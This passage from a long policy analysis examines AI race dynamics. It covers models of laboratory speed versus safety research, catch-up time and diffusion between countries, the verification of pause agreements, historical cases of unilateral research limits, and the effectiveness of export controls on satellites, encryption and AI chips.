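The calibration also fails if the full-speed race takes less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes a 50 per cent research share a racing laboratory's best choice. If κ keeps its original value, laboratories race at maximum speed when the takeoff takes 9 or 12 months. A longer race changes the results less. With a 36-month takeoff and κ reset to produce a 50 per cent share, a common rule still cuts the risk from 75 to 4 per cent.

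Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25 per cent instead of 75. A common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8 per cent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan does not report what one laboratory's restraint would achieve in this case. If its rivals did not respond, the risk would be about 18.5 per cent by the same averaging. One laboratory would then provide nearly a third of the common rule's smaller gain, compared with a fifth in the 75 per cent case.

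If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ makes racing laboratories choose a speed of 50 per cent, because they would go faster than that even without a prize for speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median risk estimates were 5 to 10 per cent. If the researchers are right, the model's main results may not apply, although the surveys did not ask about a race at full speed, which should be more dangerous than the average scenario.

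### Better safety research in the same race

A funder who makes safety research more productive also affects how fast the laboratories go. When models are safer, a month's delay removes less hazard, so laboratories have less reason to delay.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if research shares stay at 50% | Research share laboratories choose | Resulting risk | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
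| Gan's baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The laboratories cancel 26 to 34 per cent of the gain by racing faster. Most of the benefit remains, so their response is a reason to expect less from research on defences, but not to avoid it. Making this research 1.5 times as productive reduces the risk to 59 per cent, about as much as if one laboratory withdrew almost completely from the race. Doubling its productivity reduces the risk considerably further. Which of these a funder should pursue depends on what a doubling would cost, which the model does not include.

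These figures also assume that all three laboratories use the better methods. If the productivity of safety research doubles but only one laboratory benefits, and none of them changes speed, the same averaging gives a risk of about 65 per cent instead of 32.

Requiring more safety research has a similar side effect. If every laboratory had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, they would raise their capability share to 75 per cent and the risk would be 54 per cent. Gan therefore expects the safety audits in the White House accord of September 2026 to leave the incentive to race intact.

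Economists call this response risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster because of a seatbelt. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which the effect can be much stronger. The model, by Robert Trager and colleagues, assumes that companies can trade safety for performance. After a breakthrough in alignment, they can build a more powerful system at the same level of risk, and competition may lead them to use up the whole benefit. But if a company already builds the most powerful system it can, it cannot easily go further, so a breakthrough does make its system safer. Safety research may therefore help most with the most reckless companies, provided they use it.

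Gan's laboratories show the same pattern. Once they reach the 95 per cent limit they cannot go faster, and the share of the gain they give back falls from 34 to 29 per cent. The effect should also be weaker for defences that mainly protect other people. A pathogen detector saves lives, but it does little to reduce a laboratory's risk of losing its own business in a catastrophe, so it gives the laboratory less reason to speed up.

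### How people behave in a simulated race

Gan's model assumes that laboratories calculate perfectly, which real executives may not do. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. The unsafe choice also earned slightly more in each round.

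Only winners risked losing everything. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent risk, depending on the version of the game, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Participants chose unsafe development in 64 per cent of decisions when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and in 56 per cent in both of the riskier versions. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that participants would choose unsafe development less often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general taste for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

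The opponent's last move had the largest effect on participants' choices. In the researchers' fullest analysis, if a participant had just chosen safe development and otherwise had a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe development in the next round, that chance rose to about 65 per cent when the opponent had just chosen unsafe development. If both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the chance from 50 to about 57 per cent.

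The statistical evidence for this effect of lagging is weak. The result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when each player's opening move is excluded (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the relationship is slightly reversed. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The response to the opponent's last move is much more robust, but it is also a correlation, since each move depends on everything earlier in the race.

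If companies behave like the experiment's participants, a cautious choice by one should make its rival's next choice somewhat more cautious. This would be another source of negative leakage, arising from reciprocity rather than fear of shared disaster. In the experiment, one player's recklessness could not harm the other, so the participants, unlike Gan's laboratories, had no reason to slow down for common safety. They were also playing for a few pounds against a single opponent.

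The effect of lagging, if real, would matter most for the laboratory that holds back. If it chooses safe development and its rival does not, it falls half a step behind in every round, and so becomes more likely to abandon its restraint.

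## What happens when one country slows its own research

A government can impose a rule on every laboratory in its territory, but foreign laboratories are free to continue. The delay the rule gains therefore depends on catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability if the leader stops. A follower six months behind catches up in six months if it keeps up its pace. But if much of its progress came from learning from the leader, it has less left to learn as it gets closer, so it slows down and takes longer.

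### Catch-up time and diffusion

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a follower's progress into two parts. Its own research advances at speed a. Diffusion, the flow of ideas, code, model outputs and staff from the leader, closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G each month:

follower's speed = a + δG

If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, and a stays constant, the follower draws level after

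T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

Suppose that both countries advance ten units a month and the follower is 60 units, or six months, behind. Two of the follower's ten monthly units come from its own research and eight from diffusion of the leader's work, so diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap each month. After the leader halts, the follower covers about 41 units in the first six months and needs another six months for the last 19. Catching up therefore takes 12 months, twice the original lead.

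In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as computing power grows and AI models improve. The follower starts six months behind, draws 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, and no help from diffusion, would need 4.4 months, because it would have more chips than the leader had when it did the same research six months earlier.

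Gan calculated the 81 per cent, which nobody has measured, as the amount of diffusion needed to reconcile two figures the AI Futures Project proposed, a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. In the simpler version with constant speeds, a 12-month catch-up implies that the follower gets 94 per cent of its progress from the leader if the lead is four months, and 58 per cent if it is eight. The follower's own research in the model is also very weak, equal to what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its computing power.

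A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the 60-unit example, the follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least two units a month, the speed of the follower's own research, but the lead shrinks. If the leader advances four units a month, the gap eventually settles near 15 units. The follower could then catch a halted leader in about five months instead of 12, so a country that has slowed its research for years has less time if it later needs to stop completely.

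### Domestic rules that raise global risk

Gan then adds the danger from the follower's own models, using the same illustrative risks as in the laboratory model. The follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does when the leader goes at full speed. The table shows the probability that either country causes a catastrophe.

| What the leader does | Risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Risk if both countries carry on to the finish |
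|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Puts 5% of computing power into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Obeys a monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models to do research | 87% | 97% |

Without a foreign rival, the last two rules would both reduce the risk. The ceiling would cut it from 75 to 65 per cent, and the rule about older models would cut it to 68. If there is a rival, and the first country to finish ends the danger, both rules make the world more dangerous than an unrestrained race would. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most capable, which gives the follower time to catch up. Two countries then have very dangerous models instead of one. A fixed limit on capability research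 spreads the delay over the whole period, so more of it comes while the models are still fairly safe.

A limit that is too strict also fails. In the laboratory model, the best common rule left only 0.06 per cent of computing power for capability research. After about 14 months, a foreign follower would overtake a country that obeyed this rule.

The first column of risks depends on the strong assumption that the first country to finish can stop the other's programme from causing harm, for example through a defensive intervention. If it cannot, a 12-month pause by the leader reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. The risk also falls to 94 per cent if both countries race but the follower adopts half of the leader's progress in safety. If the leader pauses to do safety research and the follower adopts half of that progress, the risk falls to 47 per cent. A pause gives the leader time to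 learn how to make models safer, and sharing the results protects people from the follower's models too.

### How long a verified agreement can hold

In Gan's model, a pause of up to a year by the leader alone works almost as well as a joint one. The risk is 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and 27 per cent if both countries do, provided that the first to finish ends the danger. An agreement allows a longer pause. The follower would overtake a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months, whereas a joint pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7 per cent and one of 36 months to 2.3 per cent.

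A joint pause becomes harder to protect over time, even if both countries comply. Each keeps adding chips, so a secret programme would progress faster the later it began. If the follower started cheating at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it started after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. Inspectors would therefore have less time to find a programme that started later, even though neither country had gained on the other before the cheating began.

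To work out when an agreement fails, Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, it is back in the race and gets 1. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught reaches 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. The less time inspectors have to catch a cheat, the more inspection is needed to keep the chance that high. If they have less than 6.9 months, inspection costs more than the 1.5 each country gains from the agreement, and neither will pay for it.

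In this example, the agreement holds until month 18.9. If the countries also do equally good safety research and can verify it, the agreement becomes more valuable and holds until month 25.5. Halving the cost of inspection extends it to month 31.8, near the end of the planned 36-month pause, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after catching a cheat, the agreement holds only until month 10.9.

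More evenly matched rivals have less time to react. If a follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it would not be part of any agreement at the original inspection cost, but an agreement could begin at half that cost.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs, so the dates are not forecasts. They change if the risks in the game are set to match those in the rest of the model. A race would then be so deadly at first that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than resume racing, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Agreement would then be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A 32 per cent chance of detection may also be too low, since a country that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three. Under other assumptions, inspection would probably still have to get faster for as long as chips accumulate.

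### How far behind are Chinese models?

China is the follower that American politicians worry about most. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best American models on 3 December 2026, meaning that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on a combined index of tests 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

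Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models were on average seven months behind between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in hacking ability in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated a gap of four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

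The choice of tests explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private ones are probably a better guide. American companies may also have stronger models than the ones they have released. Anthropic's staff, for example, could use Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

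All of these estimates measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. Catch-up time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated both for Chinese developers in July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched American models from 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier on Epoch AI's index, and was less than two months behind on another popular index. But on the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, a Chinese model would not match Mythos Preview until eight to nine months after Mythos Preview was announced.

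Even the forward estimate does not quite measure how long Chinese developers would take to catch up if American companies halted. It extends a trend from years in which American companies kept advancing and Chinese developers kept learning from them, and a halt would probably change that trend.

### How much followers learn from the leader

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely train on such synthetic data, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls this arguably the most useful everyday method in AI research. The dispute is about companies that do this with a rival's model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

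Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

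Followers also learn from seeing that an approach works. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. But *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that o1's release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is more sceptical that copying can replace chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Distillation might let a follower match broad frontier abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The follower still has to run its own trial-and-error training, which takes months. American companies can also get ideas by studying Chinese open-weight models.

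This estimate can be compared with Gan's figure of 81 per cent for the share of a follower's progress that comes from the leader. Gan assumes that research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power. If copying makes a follower's chips four times as useful, its research goes twice as fast, so half of its progress comes from the leader. For the share to be 81 per cent, copying would have to make the chips about 29 times as useful, much more than Epoch AI thinks likely from distillation.

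If the share is a half, catch-up time is about 1.4 times the lead under Gan's simpler formula. A three-month lead would take about four months to close, and an eight-month lead about 11. An American halt in late 2026 would therefore plausibly have kept the frontier where it was for between four and 11 months, though this estimate is rough and growing computing power would shorten the time. Once in front, the Chinese developers would have nobody to learn from. If their own research were half as fast as their previous progress, the frontier would start advancing again, but more slowly than before.

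The laboratories could also stop others from learning from their models without slowing their own research. A company that keeps its best model private can still use it for research, while others cannot train on its outputs. This widens the company's lead but does not slow development at the frontier.

### American companies that use Chinese models

A country that holds back could lose customers as well as its technical lead. Some American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. The Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs considered the use of these models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years.

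Chinese models are attractive partly because they are cheap. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charged half as much for Kimi as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi scored 55 on one index and Opus scored 58. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as Kimi, so customers could get the lower price without choosing a Chinese company.

Companies can run an open-weight model in their own data centres, so a Chinese developer does not need enough chips to serve every new customer. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that releasing the weights let other organisations supply the computing power. If American companies stopped improving their models, customers could therefore quickly switch to Chinese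 ones and even run them on American chips.

However, the switch might not give Chinese developers much money for research. Moonshot earns nothing directly when a company downloads its model for free, so losing customers to open-weight models moves less money to competitors than losing them to a rival that charges for every use. Current adoption also doesn't measure leakage, because it has happened while American companies were advancing as fast as they could.

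### Would a slowdown hand over the lead?

In 2023, critics of a proposed pause argued that AI research would move to countries with looser rules. They expected the least cautious researchers to join foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely, and other governments to use the pause to invest more. As these countries caught up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to resume suddenly. Chips would have improved for years by then, so capabilities might jump too quickly for anyone to keep the systems safe.

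Politicians still make the central claim that a country slowing its own AI research would fall behind its rivals. Vice President J. D. Vance has warned that after a pause Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader, has warned that falling behind China in AI would mean falling behind everywhere. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

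Arbel and Tokson disagree, arguing that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that a leader who races ahead often pulls competitors along. In their view, the faster the United States develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have comparable systems. In *America First*, mtslive goes further, suggesting that if Chinese progress depends on American models, pacing those models might slow AI development worldwide without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models.

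Both sides could be right, since in Gan's equation the follower slows down but eventually catches up. A four-month halt could delay the frontier and leave the United States in front, while a two-year halt would probably put China ahead. The case for a halt is weaker if the halt strengthens the follower's own research. In the 60-unit example, if researchers and investors who left the leader raised the follower's own speed from two units a month to four, catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about eight. Chip controls aim to lower the follower's own speed.

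A country may also prefer to pause even when it knows its rival will not. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster from racing. In the case they call "Subversion", the leader pauses because it is so likely to win, while the follower races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. If both fear disaster enough, neither wants to race even if the other does. The outcome depends on how each government weighs a lost lead against a catastrophe, which the model cannot determine.

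### American limits on stem cell research

Governments have slowed research in other fields on their own, and two cases give some idea of what happens to it. American scientists had been among the leaders in human embryonic stem cell research since a group in Wisconsin first isolated the cells in 1998. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to cell lines that already existed, only about 20 of which proved usable. Scientists could still create new lines with private money, but most university laboratories relied on federal grants.

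Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to count the research that built on the field's key discoveries. They compared changes in American output with changes among scientists the policy did not affect. American output fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered, mainly because of researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners.

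The shortfall does not show how much research moved abroad. Suppose that American and foreign scientists would each have published 100 papers without the policy. If Americans wrote 40 fewer and none moved abroad, the totals would be 60 and 100. If 25 papers moved abroad instead, the totals would be 75 and 125. American output would be 60 per cent of foreign output in both cases, although the leakage rate would be zero in the first and 100 per cent in the second. The comparison also cannot show whether foreign laboratories slowed down because they had fewer American results to build on.

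Some scientists did leave, including Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell researcher who moved from California to Cambridge, England, in 2001. But American research recovered while the policy was still in force, which suggests that much of the missing work was delayed rather than lost. California replaced some of the money after its voters agreed in 2004 to spend $3 billion on stem cell research. President Barack Obama lifted the limits in 2009.

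By then scientists had found a substitute for embryonic stem cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like them, and in 2007 groups in Kyoto and Wisconsin did the same with human cells. Limits on embryo research probably made this alternative more attractive, but the discovery came from Japan, so it is hard to credit the American policy with it.

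The recovery may be weak evidence about what would happen with AI. Bush withheld money but left the research legal, so well-connected scientists could find other funding. Frontier AI companies do not depend on federal grants, and a government that wanted to slow them would have to forbid some of their work. Private funding would not make that work legal at home, so more of the research would stop or move abroad.

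### European limits on genetically modified crops

Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, and research on them shrank. The European Commission reported in 2003 that applications for field trials had fallen by 76 per cent since 1998. Of the companies that replied to its survey, 61 per cent had cancelled projects in the previous four years, often because the rules were unclear or the market was uncertain.

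Part of this work went abroad. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, and research moved with it. BASF also stopped developing crops meant only for European farmers, and nobody elsewhere had much reason to take over a potato designed for European fields. The Commission's figures do not separate research that moved from research that stopped, so they cannot give a leakage rate for the industry.

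Europe's restrictions did not stop genetically modified crops from spreading elsewhere. Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of them in 1996 and about 190 million in 2019, almost none of it in Europe. European farmers meanwhile fed their animals imported modified soya.

Europe had more influence over crops whose producers needed European buyers. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a wheat that could survive its weedkiller, after farmers in North America worried about losing buyers in Europe and Japan. Leakage for that crop was negative, because European reluctance helped to stop work in America too. Soya kept spreading because European buyers accepted it as animal feed. This suggests that a country's restraint on AI will have more effect abroad if foreign developers need its customers. But American customers who are happy to use Chinese models would give Moonshot no reason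 to slow down.

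## Export controls imposed by one country

A country can also try to slow foreign research without restricting its own, by withholding something that foreign researchers need. An export control forbids companies to sell certain goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence. One government can impose it alone, so it looks like an exception to the claim that slowing AI needs everyone to cooperate. Whether it works depends largely on who else can supply the same thing.

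### How a control fails

Suppose American companies sell a country 100 machines a year, and the American government bans the sales. A European rival then sells the country 60 more machines a year, and the country's own factories make an extra 20. The country's buyers get only 20 fewer machines, so the leakage rate is 80 ÷ 100, or 80 per cent.

Leakage can also get worse over time. If the European company earns $1 million on each machine and spends half of that on research, the 60 extra sales add $30 million a year to its research budget. Its next machine is better and may win customers the ban never affected. The country's own manufacturers may gain even more. They used to compete with superior American machines, but now local customers have to buy what they make, and the revenue and experience help them improve. The American companies have lost some of the income that paid for their research.

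American regulators use the term "foreign availability" for the condition that makes this likely. The eCFR's *Title 15*, the online code of American trade rules, sets four tests for it. The target country must actually be able to get the item, from a source outside the United States, in a large enough quantity to make the control ineffective, and of comparable quality. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that an item passes all four, the Secretary must lift the national security control or approve the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse. The President can override the finding, but must then negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the foreign availability.

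Congress took a similar view in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*), which declares that controls "applied unilaterally to items widely available from foreign sources generally are less effective" at keeping those items from the people who want them. The act directs officials to limit such controls to protecting specific American interests. According to Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, Congress wants allies to join in because buyers then have fewer other suppliers and American exporters do not lose business to companies under looser rules.

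### Satellites without American parts

In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites onto the State Department's list of weapons, which falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Two American manufacturers had allegedly helped China find out why its rockets had failed, and members of Congress feared that the same knowledge would improve Chinese missiles. The State Department took over licensing in 1999. ITAR also covered parts, so a French company whose satellite contained a controlled American component needed American permission to launch it on a Chinese rocket.

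Some foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. The French company Alcatel Space advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite from 2002, and China launched the first one in April 2005. Alcatel's market share rose from around 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, according to The Space Review. In Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008), a representative of the Canadian supplier Com Dev called the delays in getting American licences unacceptable and said the company had reduced its dependence on American suppliers.

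American manufacturers' share of the communications satellite market was 45 per cent in 2000, down from a ten-year average of 75, according to industry figures reported by Flight International. The decline looked steep, but the 2000 share was based on very few sales. American companies won 13 orders and European companies won 16. If two of the European orders had gone to American companies, the American share would have been 52 per cent.

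In a survey led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, companies blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 17 per cent of American foreign sales in the industry. The American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 per cent in 1996–1998 to 41 per cent in 2002–2005. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) reviews these figures and disputes what people concluded from them.

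Government experts came to think that the controls were failing. The Defense and State Departments' *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that treating commercial satellites as weapons did not protect national security, because other countries sold equivalent ones. It added that when foreigners stop buying American parts, the United States learns less about what they are building. In Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, called the lost market share permanent.

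Hoffner shows that the American share was already recovering by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while satellites were still on the weapons list. The high share of 1996–1998 is also a misleading baseline, because manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. Customers had therefore ordered many of those satellites in the early 1990s, when ITAR applied too. The low share of the early 2000s followed the dot-com crash, which bankrupted some American satellite operators. The controls clearly did not ruin the industry, though they may have reduced its sales, since its share might have recovered sooner without them.

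The State Department discovered that the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable ITAR-free satellite, contained American parts because some American suppliers had neglected to get licences. By 2013 its manufacturer, Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned the whole ITAR-free line. Complete satellites were widely available outside the United States, but some of their components apparently were not. The United States therefore retained some influence over which European satellites could fly on Chinese rockets, although China kept developing its own satellites.

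### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In the early 1990s the State Department generally let companies export commercial encryption only with 40-bit keys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would have taken 2¹⁶ (65,536) times as long, or about 26 years.

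The US government wanted to keep foreign messages readable for its intelligence agencies and police. From late 1996 it let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to add, within two years, a way for the authorities to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export products with keys of any length to most markets, after a technical review of each product.

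By then foreign companies had filled much of the gap. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries about 18 months earlier. It judged foreign and American products to be of similar quality on average. At least 167 of the foreign products, about a fifth, used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. Far fewer can defeat a control on software, since people can copy one good program as often as they like. Software therefore meets the test of sufficient quantity very easily, though that test can save a control on machines. Encryption would probably have passed all four tests for foreign availability, but the government exempted it from mandatory reviews.

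An export control can cost sellers sales of other products as well as the controlled one. German banks could not get strong encryption in the browsers that Netscape and Microsoft exported, so the German company Brokat offered it to them. Within a few years Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software, although encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue.

The survey is weaker evidence about how much American companies lost overall. It counts products rather than sales, and it was partly funded by Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls. A 1996 government study had found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign encryption was weaker than advertised. Foreign companies also kept growing after most of the controls had ended. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and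 Vijayakumar, 2016) found that 546 of 865 products, or 63 per cent, came from outside the United States, compared with 41 per cent in 1997. Some of the growth in the 1990s would therefore probably have happened without the controls.

One government's controls did not stop foreigners from getting strong encryption, but they probably delayed its routine use, including by that government's own citizens. The 1996 study suggested that they had discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary software. The weak export versions also remained in software after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

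### Chips and the machines that make them

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The American rules also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software, which includes practically all advanced chips. A Taiwanese manufacturer therefore could not take over the sales that Nvidia gave up, whereas Alcatel had been able to do this with satellites.

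Chipmaking machines come mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government had kept them out of China since 2019 under American pressure. But ASML still sold China older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, and Japanese companies sold other equipment, so American toolmakers complained that they alone were losing business. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands followed in September with licences for the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, and extended the requirement to more models in 2024.

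Chinese factories stocked up on machines in the months before these rules took effect. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, though ASML was partly filling old orders for less advanced machines. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a surprisingly advanced chip, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made with deep ultraviolet machines. SMIC had to print some layers several times to make the circuits fine enough, which is slower and ruins more chips.

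Nvidia also kept selling to China by designing weaker chips that stayed just within the limits. When the government tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed another, the H20. Its revenue from customers with headquarters in China doubled in the following financial year, according to figures from its annual report reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*.

| Year ending | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | Chinese share |
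|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well. It later relented, and in December President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that by then Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead. Lilly's *NVIDIA Reports Record Earnings As AI Data Center Revenue Soars* quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that the company had not yet earned anything from the small number of H200s approved for China and did not know whether China would let them in.

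Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. The research firm Bernstein estimated its share at about 40 per cent in 2025, roughly the same as Huawei's, and forecast 8 per cent for Nvidia and 50 per cent for Huawei in 2026. Another firm, IDC, found a much smaller fall when it counted chips shipped in the first half of 2026, with 678,000 from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

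IDC's figures allow a rough estimate of how far Chinese suppliers replaced Nvidia. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 per cent in a year, or about 530,000 chips. Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, about half of that. Four smaller Chinese suppliers shipped a total of about 380,000, so if most of those were an increase on the previous year, Chinese companies fully replaced Nvidia's lost shipments in number. They did not necessarily replace the computing power, because a typical Chinese chip is less powerful than the best ones Nvidia could sell. Beijing's policy, rather than American controls, caused some of the fall in Nvidia's shipments.

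The count of 678,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's outlook. According to secwatch.observer's summary, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the company assumed in November 2026 that it would earn nothing from data-centre computing products in China in the quarter to January. IDC may have included older models, or chips that reached China through intermediaries.

Huawei has also made more chips than American officials expected. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but IDC counted more than 300,000 shipments in the first half alone. Evasion probably explains part of the difference. TSMC had reportedly made more than two million processors for Huawei's AI chips on orders from another Chinese company, without knowing they were for Huawei. Huawei could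 use that stock after TSMC ended the sales.

Smugglers also bring AI chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024. On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were bringing in computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), but he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Developers who rent chips this way need not bring them across a border, but the United States can cut off the data centre later if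 it tightens the rules.

### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

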